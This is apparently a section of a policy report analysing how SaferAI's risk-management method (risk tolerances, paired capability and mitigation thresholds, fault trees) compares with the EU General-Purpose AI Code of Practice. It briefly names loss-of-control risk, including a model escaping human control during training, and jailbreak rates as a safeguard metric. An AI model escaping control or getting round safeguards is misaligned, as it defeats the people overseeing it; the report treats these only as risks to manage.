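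### Precedents in the companies' own documents

Campos also co-wrote a study of the Code itself. In spring 2025, while the third draft was under discussion, he and his co-authors went through its safety and security measures one by one and looked for matching passages in documents AI companies had already published. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They cautioned that a match did not mean a company complied with the law.

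The study could have reached the chairs before they settled the final text, and it would have been easier to use than the ratings because it followed the order of the draft. When a company complained that a measure was unrealistic, a chair could point to other companies that had already written something similar.

The same person helped to show both that the industry has precedents for most of the Code and that it manages risk badly. These findings are compatible because the study looked for any relevant passage, while the ratings also depend on how much a passage commits a company to. In the paper on twelve companies, for example, six companies score 25% on showing that their safeguards against misuse are good enough for the level of danger, and none scores higher. Someone searching for precedents could count six, but the researchers concluded that no company had proved its safeguards were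 good enough.

The difference would have suited the chairs, who faced pressure from both sides. If some companies argued that the Code asked for too much, the chairs could cite the study to show that competitors had already promised similar things. They could use the ratings to show how vague voluntary policies were if others argued that those policies made the Code unnecessary.

The study, however, makes it harder to attribute measures in the Code to SaferAI. If five companies had already published a version of a measure, the chairs could have taken it from any of them, so its presence in the Code is poor evidence of SaferAI's influence. That influence would be easier to detect in areas where the companies had little to offer. Risk analysis is therefore a better place to look than governance, because the companies' best provisions combined score 39% in risk analysis and 75% in governance.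 These figures are only an approximate guide, since some of the frameworks behind them are newer than the Code.

### Objections to the ratings

Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that reports like SaferAI's do not take account of all its safety work. SaferAI's researchers concede this in their paper. A company may do more or less than it has written down. Their example of a company doing less is xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of the model's properties and test results) although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks in July 2025, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them.

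The researchers give several reasons for rating only the frameworks. A framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything would favour the largest companies. The researchers also believe that companies ought to document the listed practices publicly. They conclude that a low score means the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management.

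That is a fair defence of the method, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the scores. They measure only what companies promise, and a company can earn marks for a bad promise, such as a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers admit this as well, and say that assessing the quality of the promises would take access to internal documents and data. The Code gives the AI Office some access of that kind through signatories' Model Reports.

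A deeper objection is that the researchers took the criteria explicitly from SaferAI's framework, when a drafter would want to know whether that framework is the right one. A company that controls risk well by some other method will score badly, and its score will then look like evidence that the industry needs SaferAI's method. The researchers answer that the framework comes from long practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and that the criteria are an aspiration they do not expect a young industry to meet yet. This answers the charge that the ratings are unfair to the companies, but it does not establish that what works in a nuclear plant works for a language model. A drafter would have had to decide that on other grounds.

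The ranking also depends on the weights. By the figures in the table above, Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point. Without governance, which the first edition did not score, the two would tie at 23%, and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by 33% to 29%. Other scorecards rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's index, published the same day as SaferAI's second edition, gave Google a C minus and Meta a D. SaferAI's researchers explain that the other scorecards also count factors such as safety research, while theirs rewards firm wording, which Meta's framework has more of.

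Semafor reported that the two studies published that day agreed about the industry as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's scoring sheet has criteria that match SaferAI's. If the sheet belongs to the institute's index, as it appears to, the two studies partly used the same test, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Scores also depend on judgement. Meta's score for risk modelling fell from 69% in the July 2025 sheet to 41% in SaferAI's revised paper. xAI's rose from 1% to 31%, probably because of its new framework of August 2025. Meta's fall could reflect a change in its policy, the criteria or the markers' opinion. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about a mark, and they publish their reasons and the passages they relied on so that readers can check them.

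### SaferAI's work for G42

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then rated it. G42 came third of the twelve companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of much larger developers such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also got the highest score of any company, 90%, for describing the security level that each capability level requires.

The researchers disclose SaferAI's role in the paper's footnotes. They also publish their reasons for each score, so a sceptic can compare G42's text with that of a lower-scoring company. Both safeguards help, but the researchers reviewed the scores only among themselves, and it would have been better to have an outsider score G42. Without a full list of SaferAI's funders, it is hard to tell whether G42 paid for the help. According to Chow, SaferAI's main funders when the first ratings came out were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn.

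G42 could have done well without any favouritism, because a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will tend to meet them. Its third place may therefore show how closely it followed SaferAI's advice more than how safe it is. The problem also affects the 54% for best practices combined, because on any criterion where G42 has the top mark, SaferAI is presenting a text it helped to write as an example of what the industry can do. G42 does not lead in any of the four main categories, so the effect on the total is probably small.

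None of this could have distorted the Code through the ratings, because G42 was not among the six companies rated in the first edition and the chairs had finished their work before the later scores came out.

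## Acceptable risk fixed in advance and tied to thresholds

In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set this limit in a 1988 circular on system design. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit works out as

1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114,155 years

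of continuous flight for each such failure. A large fleet gets through those hours much faster. With 10,000 aircraft in the air at any moment, a billion flight hours would pass in about eleven years.

Campos and colleagues cite the figure to show that in aviation the regulator, rather than the manufacturer, decides how much risk is acceptable. They think regulators should also set the limit for AI, through a democratically legitimate process. When they wrote, no regulator had done so and no AI developer had stated a comparable limit. In the meantime, they want each developer to write down its own limit, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from what other dangerous industries accept.

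### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

SaferAI's method starts with a risk tolerance and ends with a rule about when to stop. A developer goes through five steps:

1. It states the tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. If the harm is hard to express in money or deaths, it describes a scenario in words and puts a number only on the probability. One example is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
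2. It divides the tolerance between kinds of risk, like a budget. A developer that wants a strong coding model might let cyberattacks use up more of the budget and accept less risk elsewhere.
3. It chooses key risk indicators (KRIs), the measurable signals that stand in for the level of risk, and sets thresholds on them. The most important ones measure the model's capabilities. Others track the outside world, such as criminals' growing use of language models.
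4. For each KRI threshold, it works out how much protection it will need once the model gets there. It states this as a threshold on a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well the mitigations work.
5. It monitors both kinds of indicator during training and after release. If the model reaches a KRI threshold and the developer cannot meet the matching KCI threshold, it puts development on hold until it can.

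The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another. Write R(k, c) for the estimated risk from a model with capability k under protection c. Risk rises with k and falls with c, and the developer has to keep

R(k, c) ≤ T

where T is the tolerance. Anyone who fixes two of these quantities also settles the third. Given a tolerance and a capability threshold, a developer can work out the weakest protection that will do. Given a tolerance and the protection it already has, it can work out how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in the latter position most of the time, because few mitigations exist for the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can still vary.

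A developer can also set a capability threshold and a level of protection without stating a risk tolerance, which is roughly what the companies do. It then accepts the risk R(k, c), whatever that turns out to be. SaferAI's staff argued in October 2024 that a company setting a capability threshold has picked a tolerance "whether they realize it or not".

### A worked example

Campos and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional rule about Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The printed sentence has damages "below $500M", evidently a slip.) The 60% score is the KRI threshold, security level 3 is the KCI threshold, and the 1% annual chance of $500 million in damage is the tolerance.

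Under this rule, a model that scores 55% needs no extra protection. If the next version scores 62% and the company has only reached security level 2, the company stops development until its security improves. A more capable model would need another pair, with a higher score and a stricter security level.

A real rule would have to be more complex than this example. Security levels describe how hard it is to steal a model, so level 3 does not stop a paying customer from using the model to attack someone. A developer would need a second KCI for misuse, and Campos and colleagues suggest some, such as a score on a benchmark of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) or the number of jailbroken conversations per month. They want a third kind of KCI, based on positive evidence of safety, for models so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. One example is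 the share of the network's components that the developer can reverse-engineer. They concede that nobody yet knew how to provide strong evidence of this kind.

The tolerance in the example also limits the chance of only one amount of damage. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million and a 0.01% annual chance of losing $50 billion both come to an expected loss of $5 million a year, so they are equal under a tolerance defined strictly as probability times severity. Most people would worry more about the larger loss. To reflect this, a developer would have to state several limits for different amounts of damage.

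Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, yet for now they leave each developer to set its own. If five developers each keep to a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the yearly chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A regulator could divide a total between companies, but the companies could hardly do so themselves without agreeing on each other's shares. This is a practical reason, besides the democratic one, for wanting a regulator to set the figure.

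### The idea in the drafts

The link between capabilities and mitigations was in the Code from the beginning. Among the drafting principles in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model with capability X would need mitigations Y. The details changed considerably between November 2024 and July 2025:

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
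|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of risk | Tiers of severity for dangerous capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk | Risk tiers, which could describe capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or scale of use | Measurable tiers that describe capabilities, with other metrics as an optional addition |
| Too much risk | At least one tier intolerable without safeguards | At least one unacceptable tier for each risk | The company explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether risk is acceptable |
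| Who sets the level | The company | The company, following AI Office guidance where available | The company |
| Link to mitigations | A mapping from each indicator or tier to mitigations | A mapping, with a margin of safety for unacceptable tiers | An outline of the mitigations for each tier, and a safety margin in the decision |
| Going ahead | The company sets conditions for stopping, and a cost-benefit analysis could let it continue | The company gives reasons for deploying, and the draft encourages it to consider benefits | The company proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |

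The numbering also changed, so "Measure 4.2" is the rule on risk tiers in the December draft but the rule on stopping in the final text.

The chairs listed the Seoul commitments among their sources at the end of the first draft, so those commitments are a likelier origin for the if-then structure than SaferAI's method. The chairs could still have taken it from SaferAI, which had published its method six weeks before that draft.

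The vocabulary doesn't support a SaferAI origin either. The first draft, published in November, asked signatories to identify "systemic risk indicators", which sound like SaferAI's key risk indicators, but SaferAI adopted its term only in February 2025. The final Code also requires companies to forecast when they will reach the next tier, an idea that goes back to the November draft. Campos and colleagues recommended something similar in February, suggesting the use of scaling laws (regularities in how models improve with size and computing power) to predict which thresholds a new model would cross.

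The requirement that tiers be measurable first appeared in either the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* or the final text, both of which came out after SaferAI's February paper. The timing means it could have come from SaferAI, which insists on measurable signals. But the drafters also required tiers to be based on capabilities, whereas the December draft would have let a company use expected harm or a harmful scenario instead. Expected harm is much closer than capabilities to what SaferAI means by a tolerance. The change brought the Code nearer to the capability thresholds that companies were already using, so a company that wanted continuity with its existing policy is at least as likely as SaferAI to have asked for it.

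### What the final text requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the decision about acceptable risk into two measures. Measure 4.1 covers the criteria and how a company applies them, and Measure 4.2 covers what the company does with the result.

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities. At least one must lie above the model's current level, so the signatory has to define the next tier before the model reaches it. If tiers do not suit a particular risk, the signatory may use another criterion, except for the four risks that every signatory must consider.

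The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why this method is adequate. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory's framework to outline the mitigations needed at each tier, so a model that reaches a higher tier may still be acceptable with stronger mitigations. SaferAI's pairs of thresholds work in the same way.

The decision also has to include a safety margin, which takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

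- the model or its surroundings may change after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do;
- the mitigations may fail, for example because somebody gets around them.

The Code does not set the size of the margin. A company that considers a 60% score on some test dangerous might act at 50%, and it would have to justify the ten-point gap in its Model Report. The margin was already in the December draft, which predates SaferAI's paper. Campos and colleagues address part of the same problem by asking for tests that give an upper bound on what a model can do.

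The Code can be said to adopt SaferAI's proposal to fix thresholds in advance. Papadatos welcomed this part because companies would have to decide beforehand which capabilities are unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. This slightly overstates the requirement, since the Code lets a company decide how much weight each tier carries. But the company must write down its rule before it knows whether a particular model will pass.

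It is less clear how far in advance a signatory must define acceptable risk. It has to complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Act requires that notification within two weeks of the company meeting the computing threshold or knowing that it will. A new signatory therefore has about six weeks, which may run out before training starts or partway through. The December draft would have required the framework before the final training run, as SaferAI also preferred.

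A signatory may also change its thresholds later, but it must record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. Anthropic removed a commitment on insider threats days before it released Claude 4. The Code would not necessarily forbid such an edit, but the company would have to explain it to the AI Office.

### Nobody has to state a number

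In SaferAI's method, the developer uses a separate risk tolerance to work out where the capability threshold should be. The Code has no equivalent figure. Its glossary ties each tier to a level of systemic risk, but a company describes the tier by what the model can do and argues in words that the resulting risk is acceptable.

Measure 4.1 allows companies to include risk estimates as well as capabilities in their tiers. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm, and one permitted format combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A signatory could use that format to express SaferAI's 1% chance of $500 million in damage, or it could simply write "moderate", which the measure also gives as an example. The code does not require a company that estimates risk in numbers to state the number at which it would stop.

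The Code allows a quantitative risk tolerance but does not mention a numerical limit, even as an example, so this report counts the proposal as not taken up. Quantitative tolerance is the most distinctive part of SaferAI's proposal, and its staff said in October 2024 that risk tolerance and analysis were the most important part of the framework. The parts of SaferAI's method that did enter the Code are mostly those that developers and governments had already endorsed at Seoul.

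The Code also did not adopt the proposal that regulators set the tolerance, although the December draft had moved in that direction. That draft asked for tiers on a fixed scale, comparable between companies where possible. Companies would have followed any AI Office guidance on choosing tiers, including on the unacceptable level of risk, so the AI Office could eventually have published a common limit. The final measure omits both the common scale and the reference to guidance. The Commission has published nothing that shows who objected. Companies had an obvious reason to prefer the final version, and the AI Office may also have been reluctant to take responsibility for declaring a particular chance of disaster acceptable.

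SaferAI may not have pressed for the Code to include a risk tolerance set by regulators. Two days after the Code came out, Papadatos wrote that thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent but were still hard to define for every risk because AI risk management was so immature. He wanted future regulation to work towards them and, like the February paper, gave the FAA's limit as the model. SaferAI apparently saw a regulator's tolerance as a goal for later laws, so its absence from the Code is not evidence that the chairs rejected a request for one.

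### Protection against theft

SaferAI's KCIs and the Code match most closely on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to set a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", and the signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

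Samwald and colleagues write that a company should expect an outside attacker with the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The attacker already has substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. This is the most concrete standard in the chapter's rules on acceptable risk, and the drafters set it themselves instead of leaving it to the companies.

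There are three differences from SaferAI's version:

| | SaferAI's containment KCI | The Code's Security Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A particular KRI threshold, such as a test score | Any model with systemic risk, unless a more capable model is freely downloadable |
| Basis for the level | The protection needed to keep risk below the tolerance | A minimum for all signatories, plus whatever other attackers the company expects |
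| Outside checks | External audit before the level counts as valid | Independent security reviews, as appropriate, if the company lacks the expertise |

The Code's minimum is stricter than SaferAI's method in one respect, because it applies even to a model that has crossed no capability threshold. Above that minimum, the Code is looser. A company should count foreign intelligence services among the "other expected threat actors" once its models become valuable enough to attract them, but the Code does not set a capability level at which it must. Measure 6.2 lets companies introduce the defences in stages as a model's capabilities grow.

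The Code also refers directly to RAND, the source of SaferAI's security levels. Measure 7.3 requires a signatory to explain in its Model Report how its defences meet the Security Goal, including how far they follow relevant standards or guidance, and gives RAND's report as the example. The chairs therefore did not need SaferAI as an intermediary.

The Code has no comparable standard for misuse. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and signatories have to test whether their mitigations work. But they do not have to say in advance what result would be good enough, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The Code therefore only partly adopts SaferAI's proposal for measurable mitigation targets, since it defines an attacker for theft but sets no target for misuse. SaferAI's review of twelve companies found none that gave such a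 number, so the drafters had no industry precedent to copy.

### The dispute over numerical tolerances

The main objection to a numerical tolerance is that nobody has the data to apply it. Aircraft parts fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and calculate the chance of several happening together. There is no such record of AI-enabled disasters, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 5% a year, five times a limit of 1%. Ten years would still pass without one about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and during those years the company could claim that its record supported an estimate below the limit.

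A precise limit can also hide how imprecise the estimates are. In a hypothetical case, one expert puts the yearly chance of some harm at 0.1% and another at 10%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, well above a 1% limit. Their geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, is exactly 1%. Whether the model passes then depends on which average is used.

The company estimating the risk usually also wants to release the model, and it can choose the experts, the scenarios and the method of averaging. An invented figure of 0.8% may look more authoritative than an admission that the risk is unknown, and readers of the final report may find it harder to challenge than an openly stated judgement.

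SaferAI accepts much of this. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of protection keeps risk below a tolerance, and that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm in the real world. In October 2024 SaferAI's staff wanted both probability and severity expressed in numbers, but in the February paper they softened this demand and accepted a verbal description of severity in the short term.

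Their main defence is that a company that leaves out the number still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. In the October post they describe a conversation they had often had about ASL-3, one of Anthropic's levels of dangerous capability with matching safeguards. One person worries about a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts its chance at about 5% with the planned safeguards, which implies an expected toll of at least 50,000 deaths. When asked, the second person says 5% is acceptable because the risk could not go much lower and doing nothing would be at least as dangerous. The two disagree about how much risk is worth taking, not about any test result, and a capability threshold on its own would have hidden that.

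SaferAI's staff suspect that some developers already make numerical risk estimates privately but do not publish them because "numbers seem unserious". Without published estimates, outsiders have nothing specific to dispute. An explicit limit on acceptable risk would also let the public compare AI with other hazardous industries. It would help regulators too, because it could stay the same as models change, while a limit on capability would need constant revision.

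SaferAI cites nuclear power as evidence that poor risk estimates can improve. By its account, early estimates of the chance of a reactor accident were bad, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods. Outsiders criticised the methods, experts and regulators refined them together, and the industry came to understand much better how reactors fail, and plants became safer. SaferAI's staff expect the same in AI if companies start making estimates before they are good at it.

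The comparison with nuclear power is encouraging but limited. Reactor engineers who had never seen a meltdown could still test pumps and valves, and so check parts of their estimates against experience. AI researchers can do this for some steps of a scenario, such as whether a model finds a software flaw. They have much less evidence for estimating how many criminals will try an attack, partly because criminals change their behaviour when defences improve. Nuclear experts also had to satisfy a regulator that could examine their methods, whereas outsiders can't help correct an AI company's method if the company keeps it secret.

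The nuclear example also supports estimates better than it supports limits. In SaferAI's account, the benefits came from calculating risks and exposing the calculations to criticism, and a company can do both without promising to stop at a particular figure. The Code similarly requires an estimate of each risk and gives the AI Office access to it, but does not require a numerical limit. This is a reasonable compromise for as long as estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It depends on companies using numbers, though, because a rating such as "moderate" gives critics very little to correct.

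A published numerical limit would still constrain a company in a way that estimates cannot, because the company would have to raise the limit openly to release a model that exceeds it. A company that has promised only to keep risk "acceptable" can change what it means by the word without telling anyone. The Code reduces this problem by requiring written criteria and a record of changes, but a company can satisfy both requirements with fairly vague wording.

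### The duty to stop

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must make them acceptable before proceeding. Depending on the case, it holds back the model, restricts access, or withdraws a model it has already released. It then adds mitigations and repeats the assessment.

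This proposal counts as adopted in the Code. SaferAI calls for a halt to development or release when a developer cannot meet the required KCI threshold, and the Code calls for one when the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues consider it important to cover development because a model could escape human control during training. The Code is vaguer, however, about how a halt in development would work. The specific steps in Measure 4.2 concern access to the model on the market, and none of them requires suspending training.

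The AI Act's scope may narrow the duty further. Papadatos reads the Act as covering only models on the EU market, which would leave out a model that a company trains and uses solely for its own research. On that reading, a developer could judge a model too dangerous to sell and still use it to build the next one. Papadatos calls this a crucial gap for loss-of-control risks.

The stopping rule became stricter in one way during drafting. Under the November draft, a company that had met its own conditions for stopping could have continued after presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final measure has no such exception. Supporters of an exception could argue that a powerful model may also do great good, or that a careful company achieves little by stopping while its competitors continue.

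Anthropic said in a report on its Claude 3 Opus model that it aimed never to train, store or deploy models with catastrophically dangerous capabilities unless its safeguards brought the risk below acceptable levels. SaferAI's staff quoted the passage in 2024 and pointed out that Anthropic had not said what level was acceptable. Anthropic has since moved in the opposite direction. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

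The European Commission lists Anthropic among the companies that have signed the whole Code, and Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company without a lead over its competitors. The company has to judge the risks "stemming from the model", which most naturally means its own model, whatever its competitors are doing. If Anthropic judged a model's risks unacceptable and released it in the EU anyway because a competitor was close behind, it would break its commitment under the Code even if its own policy allowed the release.

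A dispute about what "acceptable" means is more likely than an open conflict. Anthropic writes its own acceptance criteria, and could argue that a model adds little risk if similar models are already available. The Code does not expressly rule out this argument, but Anthropic would have to convince the AI Office that its criteria keep the risk acceptable. A numerical tolerance would make the argument harder to make. If the limit for harm from its own model were 1% a year, Anthropic could cite a competitor's model as a reason to raise the limit, but not as evidence that its own model met the limit.

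## Identifying, modelling and estimating risks

Before a company can compare a risk with its tolerance, it has to identify the risk, model how it would lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. SaferAI puts the first two tasks under risk identification, whereas the Code treats modelling as part of analysis.

### How SaferAI wants companies to look for risks

In SaferAI's method, Campos and colleagues ask developers to start by working through published risk taxonomies, such as the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from the research literature. A developer may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must justify and document the decision. This is a demanding test. Experts disagree about whether a language model could escape its developer's control, for example, so that risk stays on the list.

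A catalogue contains only risks that somebody has already thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), citing an earlier review of risk-assessment techniques, warns that a catalogue can also look more complete than it is. SaferAI therefore adds open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company explore the model without keeping to a list of known dangers.

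Campos and colleagues give the ability to read long inputs as an example of what such testing might find. A developer might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned the relevant science in training. But a user can give the science to a model that can read very long documents, and the model can then help without having been trained on it. A developer that had relied on that assumption would have to redo its assessment.

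The testers need relevant expertise, enough time and proper access to the model, and the company must promise not to suppress outside testers' findings. Since many findings will turn out to be minor, Campos and colleagues suggest sorting them in stages. The team might first draw a fishbone diagram, which groups the possible causes of an event. Only findings that still look serious go on to full risk modelling.

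Open-ended testing before release will probably miss harms that appear only after other companies have built the model into their products, or after people have used it for months. Testers also cannot tell whether they have stopped finding new risks because there are none left or because they have run out of ideas.

### Event trees and fault trees

The last part of SaferAI's proposal is risk modelling, which sets out step by step how a risk could turn into harm. The nuclear power and aviation industries do this with two kinds of diagram, usually together.

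An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards. Suppose a pipe breaks in a reactor. At the first branch the emergency cooling either works or fails, and at the second the containment building either holds or leaks. Each path through the tree ends in a different outcome, from a repair bill to a release of radioactivity.

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. The emergency cooling might fail because both of its pumps fail, or because it loses power. If each pump fails one time in 100 when needed, and the power one time in 1,000 (all the figures here are invented), the chance that the cooling fails is

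0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for both pumps

0.0001 + 0.001 − (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011 for pumps or power

The subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which the pumps and the power fail together. The result is the probability at the event tree's first branch. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the containment leaks one time in ten, the yearly chance of a release by this path is 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1, or about one in nine million.

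The trees also show where to spend money. Loss of power causes about ten of every eleven cooling failures in this example, so a backup generator would help a great deal and a third pump hardly at all. But the calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal whether they do. If a single flood can disable both, the figure of 0.0001 is too low.

Campos and colleagues want AI developers to break paths to harm into measurable steps, such as a criminal group using a language model to find flaws in software. They say developers should start with the most severe and probable scenarios, record the methods, experts and scenarios they used, and share this record with the people affected.

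### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals attempt 50 attacks a year on a certain kind of target. Each attack needs three steps to succeed: getting into the network, finding a way to the important systems, and shutting them down before anyone notices. The probabilities of these steps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, each assuming that the attackers have completed the step before. One attack then succeeds with probability

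0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

and the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Now a new AI model helps attackers with the second step and raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.3. Each attack succeeds with probability 0.003, and the yearly chance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰ ≈ 13.9%

If the developer's tolerance is 10%, it can't release the model as it is. To meet that tolerance, each attack's probability of success must be at most about 0.0021. The probabilities of the first and third steps multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the developer's safeguards must hold the probability of the second step to about 0.21. This means removing a little under half of the help the model gives.

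This gives the developer a specific target for its safeguards and exposes assumptions that others can dispute. If the model also makes attacks cheaper, and criminals attempt 100 a year instead of 50, the yearly chance without safeguards is about 26%. The safeguards would then have to keep the probability of the second step to about 0.105, almost what it was before the model existed. A developer that tested only how well the model performs the second step would miss the effect of the extra attempts.

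The answer is also sensitive to errors in steps that have nothing to do with AI. If the probability of the third step is between 0.02 and 0.1, the yearly chance with the new model and 50 attacks is between about 6% and 26%. Better tests of the model would not narrow that range, because it comes from uncertainty about how quickly defenders notice an attack.

### How the Code identifies risks

Measure 2.1 gives signatories two ways to identify risks. One is a fixed list of four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

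The other route is to search for further risks. The company starts from the broad types of risk in an appendix to the Code, which according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. It lists the risks of these types that its model could pose, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic.

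In making this list, Samwald and colleagues require the company to consider, alongside its own reflections, serious incidents and near misses, what it learns from monitoring models already on the market, and information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. Ziosi and colleagues note that the sources of risk it has to examine under the Code include a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using other software). They find that developers' own frameworks pay less systematic attention to affordances and to the setting in which people use a model.

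The Code therefore partly matches SaferAI's proposal to start from known risks and justify each exclusion. It makes companies begin with a broad set of risk types. It is stricter than SaferAI's rule for four risks, which companies may not exclude, and looser for the rest, because Measure 2.1 lets a company drop a risk that it judges not to be systemic, without requiring scientific agreement. The overlap does not suggest that SaferAI was the source, since the types of risk come from the AI Act's own definition of systemic risk and working from a list is ordinary practice in risk management.

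The Code also partly adopts the proposal for open-ended testing. Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but this testing is part of analysing risks the company has already identified. A team studying cyberattacks, for example, has to look for surprises in that field. SaferAI wants testing with no particular risk in mind, which the Code does not clearly require. One team's findings could still alert the company to a new risk, since Measure 2.1 requires it to consider relevant information about the model.

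The list of risks changed more between drafts than the method did. The first draft had a section on the taxonomy of systemic risks, which the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) listed for separate comment. That section named six types: versions of the present four, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, only four types were required, and risks to fundamental rights had moved to a second list that companies could consider. The final text kept the four but also required a process that starts from the wider types of risk.

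### The dispute over the list

Members of the European Parliament and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group, argued that the drafters had sidelined risks to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, argued that the drafters had over-represented remote risks.

The first objection has a strong legal basis. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights alongside public health, safety and public security, so a code that made risks to those rights optional would have narrowed what the legislators agreed. The objection also matters a good deal in practice, because a company with limited staff will test first for whatever it has to report on.

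The second objection is that a catastrophic loss of control has no historical record from which to estimate the risk, whereas researchers can document discrimination by existing models. But the four required risks are not all equally remote. In their methodology paper of December 2025, Murray and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their first subject partly because AI was already increasing the risk.

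The drafters answered the first objection through the structure of the final text, under which a signatory now has to consider fundamental rights when it compiles its list and can't treat the whole subject as voluntary. It may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that type. If the signatory and the AI Office disagree about what belongs on the list, they should read the appendix in good faith under a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation), considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

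That definition also gives the drafters a reasonable ground for treating discrimination differently from help with a biological weapon. It covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants too. In their statement on the final chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs likewise describe its subject as the duties of providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. This argument is less convincing where a more capable model makes a rights violation possible on a new scale, for example by letting a government read and sort every citizen's messages.

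On remote risks, the text appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of data is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. Samwald and colleagues say companies should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. This justifies looking at dangers that have not yet occurred, but does not explain why these four deserve a guaranteed place over others.

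The final text partly addresses the criticism of the rights provisions. The required process again includes fundamental rights, but companies may later treat a rights risk they identify less rigorously than the four named risks, because only those four must have measurable capability tiers.

SaferAI's published work gives some support to both sides of this dispute. Its rule on exclusions would have kept discrimination on the list, because there is no scientific consensus that the risk is negligible. But Murray and colleagues designed their quantitative method for the Code's four risks, and say they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour-market disruption.

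### Modelling and estimation in the Code

Measure 2.2 requires a company to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, in a number and level of detail appropriate to the risk. The company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model. Samwald and colleagues suggest literature reviews, incident databases, studies of competing models and forecasts of trends, among other methods. In the worked example, a company would look at this step for the number of attacks a year and how quickly defenders notice them.

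Measure 3.3 then requires the company to model the risk, building on its scenarios and using methods that are at least state of the art. This is close to SaferAI's recommendation, so the proposal counts as taken up. The measure does not mention event or fault trees, and a company could satisfy it with a different technique, but SaferAI also treats the trees as examples to learn from.

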